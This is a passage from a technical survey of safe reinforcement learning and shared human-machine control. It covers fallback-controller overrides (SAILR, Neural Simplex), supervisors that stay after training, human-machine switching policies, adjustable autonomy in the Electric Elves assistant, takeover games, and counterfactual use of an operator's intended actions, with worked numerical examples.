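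If engineers later remove the fallback controller, a learner that has come to rely on its interventions will keep accelerating. They may have to remove it, for instance because it needs a computer powerful enough to simulate every action in advance, and only the test track has one.

### Relying on rescue

Suppose the learner proposes an action $a$ that would take the system out of the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The fallback controller carries out a different action $b$ instead. The learner's information about $a$ then depends on what the program logs.

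| Logged action | Logged result | What the learner finds out about $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | the result of $b$ | It seems harmless |
| $b$ | the result of $b$ | Nothing |
| $a$ | a penalty | It is bad |

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) compared the last two on a simulated pendulum that a controller must balance upright. They trained policies with two policy-gradient algorithms for a million steps each, then tested the policies without a fallback controller from 1,000 random starting positions. A test ended early if the policy chose an action that would have taken the pendulum out of the recoverable set.

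With the fallback controller's actions in the log, both algorithms produced policies that failed all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. With penalised proposals in the log, neither policy failed once in 500 steps. Replacing bad proposals with random recoverable actions, instead of the fallback controller's, also led to 1,000 failures out of 1,000. (The penalised training runs also ended at the override, while the others continued, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed by itself.)

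None of these failures would have been visible with the fallback controller switched on. This is why *UniIntervene++* sometimes withholds help during training.

### Ending the run at the override

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that penalises the learner for proposing actions that get overridden. Saunders and colleagues had already penalised proposals their human overseer blocked. SAILR adds a rule for when to override and a proof about how the trained policy behaves without overrides.

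Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the probability that the system eventually fails if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the fallback controller $\pi_E$ acts from then on. (Later failures count for less, as later rewards do.) Let $\bar Q(s,\pi_E)$ be the same probability if the fallback controller acts immediately. SAILR overrides the learner when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\pi_E) > \eta.$$

The left-hand side is the advantage, which here measures the extra risk of letting the learner act for one more step. If the fallback controller would fail 2% of the time starting now and 5% of the time starting after the learner's action, the advantage is 0.03. With a threshold $\eta$ of 0.01, this would trigger an override.

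SAILR's rule lets the learner act as long as its action is no riskier than handing control to the fallback controller. The fallback controller therefore has to be reliable only from the states where runs begin. A simpler rule would override any action whose total risk is too high. If a robot slipped into a state where the fallback controller fails 90% of the time, the simpler rule would override everything the learner tried and hand control to a controller that is almost no use there.

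When an override happens, the fallback controller takes the real machine to safety, but the program discards everything that controller did. The learner trains on a record of the action it proposed, a reward of −1, and a move to an absorbing state with no further reward. Coding a takeover as the end of the run was a mistake in the fast/slow example, but it is deliberate here because the learner is being trained for an environment without takeovers.

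### From a constrained problem to an ordinary one

The designer wants the highest reward subject to a limit on the probability of failure. Many methods for such constrained problems penalize failure and adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the learner fails too often. The policy and the penalty keep changing in response to each other, which can make training unstable, and the learner has no protection while the penalty is too low.

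SAILR's substitute process has no constraint to enforce and no penalty weight to adjust, so any standard algorithm can solve it. This works because the rule always permits at least one action. In any state, the action with the lowest estimated risk is no riskier than the fallback controller's choice, so its advantage is at most zero.

A policy that sometimes triggers an override can be improved by making it choose a permitted action at those moments. The changed policy avoids the penalty and collects whatever reward comes next, which is never negative because SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1. So for any penalty above zero, the best policy in the substitute process never triggers an override.

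A trained policy $\hat\pi$ will usually fall short of the best one by some amount $\varepsilon$. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for what happens when it runs without the fallback controller. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, it loses at most

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would have triggered an override. Its probability of failure is at most

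$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q(\pi_E) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar Q(\pi_E)$ is the estimated risk of using the fallback controller from the start, and $\sigma$ allows for estimates that are too optimistic.

The safety bound combines the risk during training with the risk added by removing the fallback controller. During training, each step under the learner adds at most $\eta+\sigma$ to the risk, and with discounting there are effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Removing the fallback controller adds failures only in runs where it would have stepped in, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can't have many of those because each one incurs a penalty of 1.

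With a discount factor of 0.99 and exact estimates, a threshold of 0.001 adds up to 10 percentage points to the risk. But returns can be as high as 100 at that discount factor, so a policy within 1% of the best may have an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which pushes the failure bound above 100% and makes it useless. In the experiments, thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 made the bound's middle term 8 and 20, or 800% and 2,000%. The theorem explains why the design should work, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots Wagener and colleagues trained are safe.

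### A brake the learner does not have

Some fallback controllers can do things that the learner can't, such as pressing a kill switch. There may then be states where the rule permits none of the learner's own actions. SAILR therefore also requires the rule to permit at least one of the learner's own actions in every state where the learner can be overridden.

Suppose the train's ordinary brakes reduce its speed by 1 m/s each second, and only the fallback controller can use an emergency brake, which reduces it by 1.5 m/s each second. At 20 m/s with 180 m of track left, the ordinary brakes can't stop the train in time, because they need 200 m. The emergency brake needs only 133 m, so the rule lets the learner continue. If the learner brakes as hard as it can, nine seconds later the train is moving at 11 m/s with 40.5 m left. The emergency brake now needs 40.3 m, so the fallback controller has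 to take over, regardless of what the learner proposes.

If the reward for arriving fast outweighs the penalty, a learner may routinely use the emergency brake. Without the fallback controller, the train would pass the stopping point at about 6 m/s.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve this in general. Wagener and colleagues give an example where the only rewarding path earns 1 immediately and leads to an unavoidable override. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must exceed 1.11 to deter the learner if the override comes one step later, and 194 if it comes 50 steps later. For any fixed penalty, a long enough delay makes the path worth taking, and very large penalties make learning erratic.

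### What happened in simulation

In 2021, Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots and compared it with three methods for constrained problems. The first robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay inside a strip 5 units wide. Its fallback controller braked. Over ten training runs, each with 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, SAILR had fewer safety violations than the other methods. After training, it also earned more reward and was safer.

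One version predicted risk using a model with half the robot's true mass, so it expected the brakes to work twice as well as they did. It still performed well as long as the risk estimate rose gradually near the edge of the strip. When Wagener and colleagues counted only actual violations as risky, violations accumulated during training and the learned policy got worse.

The second robot was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body between 0.4 and 1.0 units above the ground. Over eight training runs of 1,250 rounds, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations than the competing methods. Its rewards were comparable with those of the best-known competitor.

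In the half-cheetah task, a learner came to depend on rescue. An intervention rule with a one-step lookahead prevented every violation during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this rule sometimes intervened too late, when the learner had no permitted action left. A rule with a 16-step lookahead produced policies that stayed safe without it.

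### Learning while the fallback controller drives

SAILR discards what happens after an override, whereas Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the learner while the fallback controller is in charge, then gives control back automatically. In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback controller stayed in charge after an override until someone re-enabled the learner by hand, and nothing corrected the learner's mistake.

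While the fallback controller runs the machine, the learner keeps proposing actions without carrying them out. A simulator computes where each proposal would have led one step later, and the program stores the proposal with the simulated result. Proposals that would have left the recoverable set get a large penalty. The program never stores the fallback controller's own actions, because copying a cautious controller could make the learner perform worse. It keeps the data from the original training, which made retraining more stable. It also collects the learner's actions under normal control, but updates the network only during takeovers.

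In the first of two main tests, a small rover had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which allowed one update. Phan and colleagues then tested the learner without a fallback controller at different stages of retraining.

| Result of 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
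|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have needed the fallback controller | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute the advantage of retraining to its focus on states the rover visits. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so this table doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings.

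The second test was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback controller can only switch off the pump, since an excessive dose can't be removed once delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the learner, which needed the fallback controller in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without a fallback controller, the learner failed all 1,000 times before retraining and never afterwards.

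Simulating each proposal requires a model of the machine. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a way to retrain the learner without one. Their learner regulated the voltage of solar panels in a small local power network. One version retrained on simulated proposals, and another on the fallback controller's actions and their observed results. The two versions worked about equally well.

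This seems to contradict the pendulum experiment, where learning from the fallback controller's actions failed completely. The results probably differ because, in the power network, the proposal that caused the takeover always went into the data with a reward of −1,000. The learner could therefore find out what it had done wrong, even if all the later data came from the fallback controller. The learner was also a good controller to begin with. Damare and colleagues had to search for inputs that would make it fail, and found between five and eight in every 100,000 starting states.

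The length of the takeovers also mattered. When the fallback controller gave control back soonest, its takeovers totalled 40 to 56 steps across all the failures in a network, and the retrained learner still failed on some of the same inputs. With longer takeovers, totalling 70 to 128 steps, it handled all of them. Damare and colleagues tested only the inputs used for retraining, so the learner might still have failed on others.

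### A better policy out of reach

A fallback controller that overrides the learner's mistakes can also keep it from discovering good strategies. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, either through a narrow passage in three steps or by a detour in six. With a discount factor of 0.9, the passage is worth 0.81 and the detour 0.59. The passage is safe, but the designer has overestimated the robot's stopping distance, so the fallback rule assigns a 5% risk to entering it, which is above the 1% threshold for overriding the robot.

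Every time the learner tries to enter the passage, the rule overrides it.

| Route | True value | Value the learner finds under SAILR |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 0.81 | −1 |
| Detour | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The learner settles on the detour, and further training only confirms this choice, because no run gets far enough to show that the passage is safe. The loss is 0.22, whereas Wagener and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 18 here, far more than the robot could ever earn.

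Raising the threshold to 5% would open the passage, but the same threshold applies everywhere, and the safety bound would then allow up to 50 percentage points of extra risk. Correcting the risk estimate is better. SAILR lets the designer refine its risk estimates during training, but the necessary data can't come from inside the passage. The designer could get them by measuring the robot's brakes somewhere else, as Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield does for its train.

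The reward bound implies that SAILR loses no reward to overrides if the best policy never triggers one. Wagener and colleagues show that the best policy meets this condition if it is perfectly safe and the override rule uses the safest possible fallback controller, exact risk estimates and a threshold of zero. If the best policy takes a small risk that the designer would have accepted, the rule may still override it.

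In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) examines when a supervisor still lets a learner find the correct value of every action. A Q-learner can't do this if the supervisor always forbids the same action in the same state, but it may be able to if the supervisor's decision depends on how the learner reached that state.

Chen's example is a robot on a four-by-four grid. Suppose it starts in the bottom left corner. If the rule forbids two moves to the right in a row, the robot can still try moving right from every square, as long as it sometimes arrives there by a move in another direction. If the rule allows a move to the right only immediately after two moves up, the robot can never move right in the bottom two rows, so it never learns what those moves are worth.

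Whether the missing values matter depends on where the goal is. If it is in the top right corner, moving up first is as good as anything else. If it is in the bottom right corner, the best route is three moves right along the bottom row, and under the second rule the learner never finds that route.

Under the first rule, the learner would discover that route but could not follow it until someone removed the supervisor. Preserving optimality in Chen's sense therefore means that the learner can still learn the best policy, though the robot may have to follow a worse one while supervised. To check in advance whether a rule preserves optimality, the designer needs a complete model of a deterministic environment, but enforcing the rule doesn't require one. Anyone with such a model could work out the best policy directly, so Chen suggests using the method when a teacher has the model and the learner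 doesn't.

### Supervisors that stay

Dependence on rescue is less of a problem if the rescuer never leaves. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, train two agents that remain together after training. A task agent pursues the reward. A safety agent sees each action that the task agent proposes and decides whether to replace it. It tries to minimise

$$\text{safety costs} + c \times \text{number of overrides},$$

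with later terms discounted. The price $c$ stops it from taking over all the time. In one test, each location in a dangerous zone carried a 50% chance of a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, if a single override avoids one such location, the safety agent should step in as long as $c$ is below 50.

The task agent receives the reward for whichever action the system carried out, with no penalty for being overridden, so it gets no direct signal to stop proposing dangerous actions. DESTA doesn't require it to stop. In one experiment, the task agent was a fixed route planner that couldn't learn, but together with the safety agent it avoided the dangerous zone. The competing methods crossed the zone because the shortest route went through it.

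DESTA starts without a trusted fallback controller, so the safety agent has to make mistakes before it can prevent them. Over five runs of a simulated lunar landing task, it still had lower safety costs during training than every other method compared. The convergence theorems assume the task agent's policy is fixed, so they don't cover both agents learning at once. Mguni and colleagues found that learning the override rule alongside the values it depends on was unstable, so they used a standard policy-gradient method for the rule instead.

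Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, start with a policy that engineers already trust, such as the rules that have run a data centre's cooling for years. They don't switch between controllers. Instead, they limit how far the learner can depart from the trusted policy, so that its total cost satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} c_i \;\le\; (1+\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{h} c_i^{E} + hb$$

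after every step $h$ of every run, including the first. Here $c_i$ is the actual cost at step $i$, $c_i^E$ is what the trusted policy would have cost, and $\lambda$ and $b$ set how much extra the designer will tolerate. If the trusted policy has cost 200 after 100 steps, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$ allow the learner a cost of up to 225.

Nobody can observe what the trusted policy would have cost, because the learner has already changed the state of the machine. Yang and colleagues therefore assume known limits on how strongly costs and later states respond to a change of action, and on how long the effects of a disturbance last under the trusted policy. From these they calculate a weight $\Gamma$, the most that one unit of deviation now could add to the difference in total cost. At each step the learner has an allowance $D$, and its action must satisfy

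$$\Gamma\,\lVert a - \pi_E(s)\rVert \le D.$$

If the learner proposes an action further away than its allowance permits, the program substitutes the nearest permitted action. Each step adds a fixed amount to the allowance and subtracts what the learner used. Observed costs can also increase the allowance.

For example, suppose the action is a valve setting, $\Gamma$ is 5 and the allowance grows by 0.5 per step. On the first step, the learner can move the valve by at most 0.1 from the trusted setting. If it keeps the trusted setting, the limit on the next step is at least 0.2. The remaining allowance affects what the learner can do, so the state has to include it, along with the costs and deviations so far.

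In a simulation of computing jobs scheduled to reduce carbon emissions, this method never broke the cost limit. But if the best valve setting is 0.5 away from the trusted one, the learner can't use it on the first step of any run, however much data it has collected. Yang and colleagues prove that with more runs, the learner's average reward approaches that of the best policy their safety rule permits. The gap between that policy and the best unrestricted one shrinks only if the designer tolerates more cost or finds tighter estimates of how the machine responds.

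## Deciding who should be in control

In most of the methods so far, the switching rule was given. Runtime assurance did optimise the switch, but only to use an untrusted controller as much as safety allowed. When a machine and a person are good at different things, the designer has the broader problem of deciding which of them should act at each moment, given that people's time should be used sparingly and every change of control is disruptive.

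### Two layers of decisions

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, split each time step into two layers. In the upper layer, a switching policy looks at the state $s_t$ and at whoever acted last, $d_{t-1}$, and picks who acts now, $d_t$. In the lower layer, that party takes an action $a_t$ from its own fixed policy $p_{d_t}(a \mid s_t)$, and the environment moves to the next state. The switching policy never chooses an action itself. It minimises the expected total cost of a run of $L$ steps,

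$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_e(s_t,a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\right],$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of what happens on the road, $c_c$ the cost of having that party in control, and $c_x$ the cost of switching. Setting $c_c$ higher for the human buys more automation, and raising $c_x$ buys fewer handovers.

If all the probabilities are known, the best switching policy comes from a Bellman equation with one term per layer:

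$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[ c_c(d') + c_x(d',d) + \sum_a p_{d'}(a \mid s)\Big( c_e(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big].$$

The decision has to depend on the control state $d$ because switching has a cost. Suppose that in heavy traffic the machine costs 2 more per step than the human, that human control costs 1 per step, and that each switch costs 3. Handing over to the human and back costs 6 and saves 1 per step, so it is worthwhile only if the traffic lasts more than six steps. If the human is already driving and the traffic clears for four steps, handing over to the machine and back would save 4 and cost 6, even if the machine drives just as well on a clear road. So on a short stretch of clear road, whoever is driving should carry on. This has much the same effect as a dwell time, but it follows from the costs instead of being a separate rule.

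### Learning how well each party drives

Usually nobody knows how a particular person drives. The learning algorithm, UCRL2-MC, starts from observed frequencies and surrounds each estimate with a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of relevant observations. Like Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm, it is optimistic: before each run, it solves the Bellman equation using the most favourable probabilities within those margins. If a human's driving in heavy traffic is still unknown, it therefore hands over the wheel to find out. (That is an efficient way to learn and an uncomfortable way to find out that somebody can't drive. The guarantee is about total cost, and it gives no protection in any single run.)

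An ordinary reinforcement learner could solve the same problem with two actions, "let the human drive" and "let the machine drive". It would estimate where the car ends up under each driver, without using its record of which way the driver steered. The two-layer version separately estimates how each driver steers and where the car ends up after each steering action, so the result of the machine steering left also helps predict what will happen when a human steers left.

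Let $T$ be the total number of steps over all runs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are as follows.

| | One team | $N$ teams on similar roads |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2-MC | $L\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert\lvert D\rvert T} + L\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert T}$ | $NL\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert\lvert D\rvert T} + L\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert NT}$ |
| UCRL2, the ordinary learner | $L\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert D\rvert T}$ | $NL\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert D\rvert T}$ |

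Here $\lvert D\rvert$ is the number of parties who can take control, and $T$ in the second column counts the steps of one team. The two-layer method has the worse bound for one team. Its advantage comes from pooling what it learns about the road across teams. The driving test described below has about 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers. With these values, if the constants omitted from the bounds are equal, the two-layer bound is about 26% higher than the ordinary one for a single team and 57% lower for ten teams.

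The test used a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars, and each run lasted ten steps. The penalty was 10 for hitting a car, 4 for a stone and 2 for grass. The machine had trained only on roads without cars. The "human" was a program that added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the penalties, then steered towards the cell with the lowest total. In later runs, the learned policy gave control to the machine in light traffic and switched to the human as traffic grew heavier.

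With one team and 20,000 runs, UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 did about equally well. With ten teams, each with a human of different skill, UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret. This is consistent with the regret bounds, but they are far too loose to predict it. Even with constants set to 1 and logarithms dropped, the bound for the single-team test is about 15 million, while a car that hit another car at every step would have accumulated only 2 million.

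### A learner that chooses its own authority

Both drivers in that test had fixed policies. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) train the machine to learn how to act and when to act at the same time. An existing controller, the baseline, is in control at first, and the machine takes over in states where it is predicted to do better.

They tried two ways of making this choice. In the first, the learner outputs one extra number along with its action, and its action goes ahead only if that number exceeds a threshold. In the second, the program asks the learner's critic to value both proposals and carries out the learner's action $a_L$ instead of the baseline's action $a_E$ if

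$$Q(s,a_L) > Q(s,a_E).$$

The task was to reach a goal on a plane, usually with a wall in the way. The baseline went straight towards the goal and got stuck whenever the wall blocked its path. When only arrival earned a reward, a learner without a baseline never found the goal. With the baseline's help, the learner found it under either method, and the combination outperformed the baseline alone. Under the first method, the learner tended to leave everything to the baseline and improve nothing. Either extra reward for progress or a penalty for proposing actions far from the baseline's solved this.

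The trained learner acted mostly behind the wall, where the baseline needed help, and the baseline still acted in more than 90% of steps. That is fine if the baseline is a few lines of code, but Gassert and Althoff also allow it to be a human. Their reward includes no penalty for human effort, so that human would be working nearly all the time. Adding a penalty like $c_c$ would push the learner to take over more often.

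The second method also relies on the learner's own critic to compare the learner's actions with the baseline's. The actor is trained to find actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, while the baseline's actions are not selected this way. The comparison may therefore favour the learner where its critic is most wrong. In this task, a mistake wasted a few steps.

### When the person may not answer

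All of these methods assume that whoever gets control will use it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes an office where this assumption was false. A system called the Electric Elves gave each member of a research group a software assistant, Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Friday often lacked the information to predict whether its user would make it to a meeting. The user knew, but might be unable to respond because they were driving or out of range.

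Scerri and colleagues use the term *adjustable autonomy* for systems that vary how much they decide for themselves. Earlier work had mostly treated this as a single choice between acting alone and handing the decision to a person and waiting. When they tried such a one-shot rule, it failed badly because their agent, Friday, could wait for an answer that never came while everyone else sat in the meeting room.

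They replaced the single choice with a planned sequence. An $A$ means the agent tries to decide, an $H$ means it gives the decision to the human, and a $D$ means it changes the arrangements to gain time, such as by postponing the meeting. In the sequence $ADAH$, the agent tries to decide, postpones if it can't, tries again, and finally asks the human. The sequence stops as soon as somebody decides.

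A small calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose asking the user carries a penalty of 0.5, and a decision by the user adds no further penalty. A guess by Friday carries an average penalty of 4, and leaving everyone without a decision carries a penalty of 10. The first postponement has a penalty of 1, and the second has a penalty of 3 because people are annoyed by then. Each postponement adds five minutes.

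| Sequence | User answers in half of all five-minute periods | User answers in one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $A$: decide alone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $H$: ask and wait | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| $HA$: ask, then decide alone | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| $HDA$: ask, postpone once, then decide | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| $HDDA$: ask, postpone twice, then decide | 2.25 | 6.7 |

It is best to ask the responsive user, postpone once and then decide, but not to ask the other user. Under a rule that compared only the first two rows, the agent would decide alone in both cases, which would burden the responsive user's colleagues twice as much as necessary.

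Friday chose its actions by solving a Markov decision process, which also covers cases where new information arrives partway through. The group used the system for more than six months, and it made many thousands of these decisions. In separate experiments, the agent decided more for itself as the penalty for transferring control rose, as one would hope. It was most independent when the penalty for postponing was either very low or very high, and least independent in between. Users also asked for some control over these decisions, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let them forbid or require particular actions, for example to make sure that certain decisions always came to the user.

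### Paying for attention

Friday can only wait to see whether its user responds. A machine may be able to prepare the operator in advance, though this has drawbacks. The earlier model with an attention process, *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, combines three Markov models: the machine under automatic control, the machine under human control, and the operator's attention. The combined state is a pair $(s,h)$, where $h$ is the level of attention. At each step the policy chooses who acts, what they do, and whether to request more or less attention. Control can pass to the operator only at certain levels of $h$, and a request may fail to change the level.

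In the example, a robot arm puts one small and one large object into a box. On each attempt, the arm alone succeeds with probability 85% for the small object and 50% for the large one. With an operator at the controls, these probabilities rise to 95% and 75%. The human effort for a step is 10 if the operator is paying attention at the end of it, and 5 otherwise.

A policy optimised only for speed requests attention at once and gives the operator whatever remains as soon as possible, while one that only minimises effort never requests attention, since the arm will eventually finish on its own. The method looks for policies between these extremes that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on the other. It first computes the best achievable value of each objective on its own, then minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls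 from those values, plus a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls.

When speed is weighted 0.8 and effort 0.2, the solution keeps the operator's attention for the large object and lets it lapse once only the small object is left. If the operator is still attentive then, they get one more try, after which the arm may take over.

This is easy to check by hand if we ignore discounting and the time it takes to get the operator's attention. The operator needs 1.33 attempts on average for the large object and the arm needs 2, so human control saves 0.67 steps for 3.3 extra units of effort, or 5 units per step saved. For the small object, it saves only 0.12 steps for 4.6 extra units, or about 37 units per step saved. That is about seven times the effort per step saved for the large object, which the arm is bad at handling.

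### Overrides that can fail

In the attention model, the operator acts only when the machine asks. In the takeover games of Banik and Hovakimyan, the operator can also act unasked, but an override succeeds only with probability $p$. The operator and the machine both try to minimise the same total cost. Let $\Delta$ be the expected future cost with the machine in control minus the expected future cost with the operator in control. A takeover attempt by the operator adds a cost of $h$, whether or not it works, and a handover request by the machine adds a cost of $a$. While the machine is in control, there are three sensible options.

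| Option | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 |
| The operator overrides alone | $h - p\Delta$ |
| Both agree to hand over | $h + a - \Delta$ |

Comparing the rows gives the threshold rule. Overriding beats doing nothing if $\Delta$ is above $h/p$, and it beats an agreed handover if $\Delta$ is below $a/(1-p)$. There is room between these two thresholds only if

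$$p \ge \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

For a less reliable operator, overriding is never the best option. The machine should then stay in control while $\Delta$ is below $h+a$, and the operator and machine should agree to hand over control when $\Delta$ is above $h+a$.

With the costs used in a *Flip-Team* test ($h = 0.35$ and $a = 0.2$), the critical probability is about 0.64. An attentive operator's overrides succeed 90% of the time, compared with 40% for an inattentive operator.

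| Operator | $\Delta$ | Override alone | Agreed handover | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.05 | Override |
| Attentive | 1 | −0.55 | −0.45 | Override |
| Attentive | 3 | −2.35 | −2.45 | Agreed handover |
| Inattentive | 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.05 | Leave the machine in control |
| Inattentive | 1 | −0.05 | −0.45 | Agreed handover |
| Inattentive | 3 | −0.85 | −2.45 | Agreed handover |

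When the stakes are low, an attentive operator should take over without being asked, which avoids the burden of a machine request. When the stakes are high, even a 10% chance of failure is too much, and agreement is worth the added burden. With an inattentive operator, every worthwhile change of control in the table requires a request from the machine.

The published theorem has a mistake in the inattentive case. It leaves the machine in control until $\Delta$ reaches $h/p$, which is 0.875 here. But a $\Delta$ below that threshold only implies that overriding alone isn't worth it. An agreed handover is better than leaving the machine in control once $\Delta$ exceeds $h+a$, which is 0.55. At $\Delta = 0.8$, for example, following the published rule would leave the machine in control and miss a saving of 0.25.

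A shared goal doesn't guarantee a good handover either. Suppose that the operator is in control and the machine would do better by 1. Giving it control takes an action from both sides and costs 0.55 in total, so it would save 0.45. But if only one of them acts, that side pays its cost and nothing changes. Both waiting for the other to start is therefore also an equilibrium, in the sense that neither can improve things alone. An earlier version of the work, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, calls the equilibrium unique, which overlooks this. In practice the two sides need a convention about who proposes a handover. (*Flip Co-op* also extends the game to partly different aims, by looking for a single function that tracks what each side gains from changing its own action.)

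In a simulated lane-keeping task with $p = 0.6$, optimal switching reduced the worst-case cost by 18.7% compared with always leaving the machine in control. But always leaving the human in control reduced it by 17.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the better driver.

The gain was larger in a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), where a simulated drone had to descend to a set height. The operator's $p$ was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end.

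| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal switching | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine always | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Optimal switching had a cost 6% lower than the human alone and 11% lower than the machine alone, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. The obvious rule of calling the human whenever the error is large did worse than never switching. The paper attributes this to unnecessary switches, but that rule switched only half as often as the optimal one, so poor timing seems a more likely cause.

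The companion paper also changes the meaning of $p$ from the chance that an attempted override works, as in *Flip-Team*, to the operator's inclination to intervene. The suggested way to estimate this is to count how often the operator intervenes. But an operator who watches closely and sees nothing wrong doesn't intervene, which lowers the estimate just as inattention would. One proposed formula multiplies the estimate $\hat p$ by $\lambda$ at every step and adds $1-\lambda$ if the operator intervened. With $\lambda = 0.9$, an estimate that starts at 0.7 falls to 0.57 after two steps without an intervention, already below the drone task's threshold of 0.6.

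If $p$ does measure attention, the assumption that an agreed handover always succeeds is also odd. Scerri and colleagues designed their system to handle requests that go unanswered. If a request reached the inattentive operator only 40% of the time, the agreed handover at $\Delta = 1$ would raise the expected cost by 0.15 instead of lowering it by 0.45.

### What the operator can see and the machine cannot

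*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that, contrary to what the discussion so far suggests, the human can still be needed when the machine is the better driver in every state. This can happen even if the machine has a perfect model and the human is worse than chance.

In their example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician's choice depends on the patient's hormone level, mood and financial situation, and the last two also affect how well the treatment works. A machine that replaces the physician has an exact model of the illness, but for privacy reasons it receives only the hormone level. In simulation, the machine did no better than picking treatments at random, and the physician did worse. A third system that received the hormone level and the physician's intended treatment before making its own choice did best.

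The intended treatment carries information about what the physician has seen. In a simpler example, an operator can hear whether a pump is rattling, and a machine can't. A valve should be open if the pump rattles and closed if it doesn't, and the pump rattles half the time. The machine alone sets the valve correctly 50% of the time. Suppose the operator has the rule backwards and occasionally slips in applying it, so their choice is right only 20% of the time. A machine that is told the operator's intended choice and does the opposite is right 80% of the time.

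Choosing who acts would not be enough here. The two-layer process can pick the operator, at 20%, or the machine, at 50%, so it would rightly pick the machine and lose the information. The machine has to see the intended action $x'$ before choosing its own action $x$, and then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_x \mid s, x'\,\big],$$

the reward $Y$ to expect from doing $x$ in state $s$ when the human was about to do $x'$. Causal researchers call this a counterfactual quantity, because it concerns the result of $x$ in a case where $x'$ would otherwise have happened.

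Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the human's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it, because a policy can always ignore the extra input. They also prove that the two policies perform equally well if the human's choice depends only on things the machine also observes. The benefit therefore comes from information the machine lacks, not from any special quality of humans. A microphone on the pump would do the same job if it picked up everything the operator listens for.

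Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) show in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that in some environments, any algorithm that ignores the intended action loses at least 0.08 per step, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, however long it trains. If an algorithm instead intercepts the intended action and experiments with alternatives, its average regret tends to zero. In their inventory example, a shop manager decides whether to restock. The best policy always does the opposite of what the manager intends and gets a reward in 90% of steps, compared with 10% for following the manager.

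The same problem affects learning from human records. Suppose a second, competent operator gets the valve right 80% of the time. In the log, opening the valve then works in 80% of cases, but a machine that opens it without hearing the pump will be right in only 50%. In the two-layer process, a hidden cue like this would undermine the pooled data about the road, because pooling is valid only if steering left has the same result whoever does it. The ordinary learner learns more slowly, but it doesn't rely on that condition because it only records how things go under each driver.

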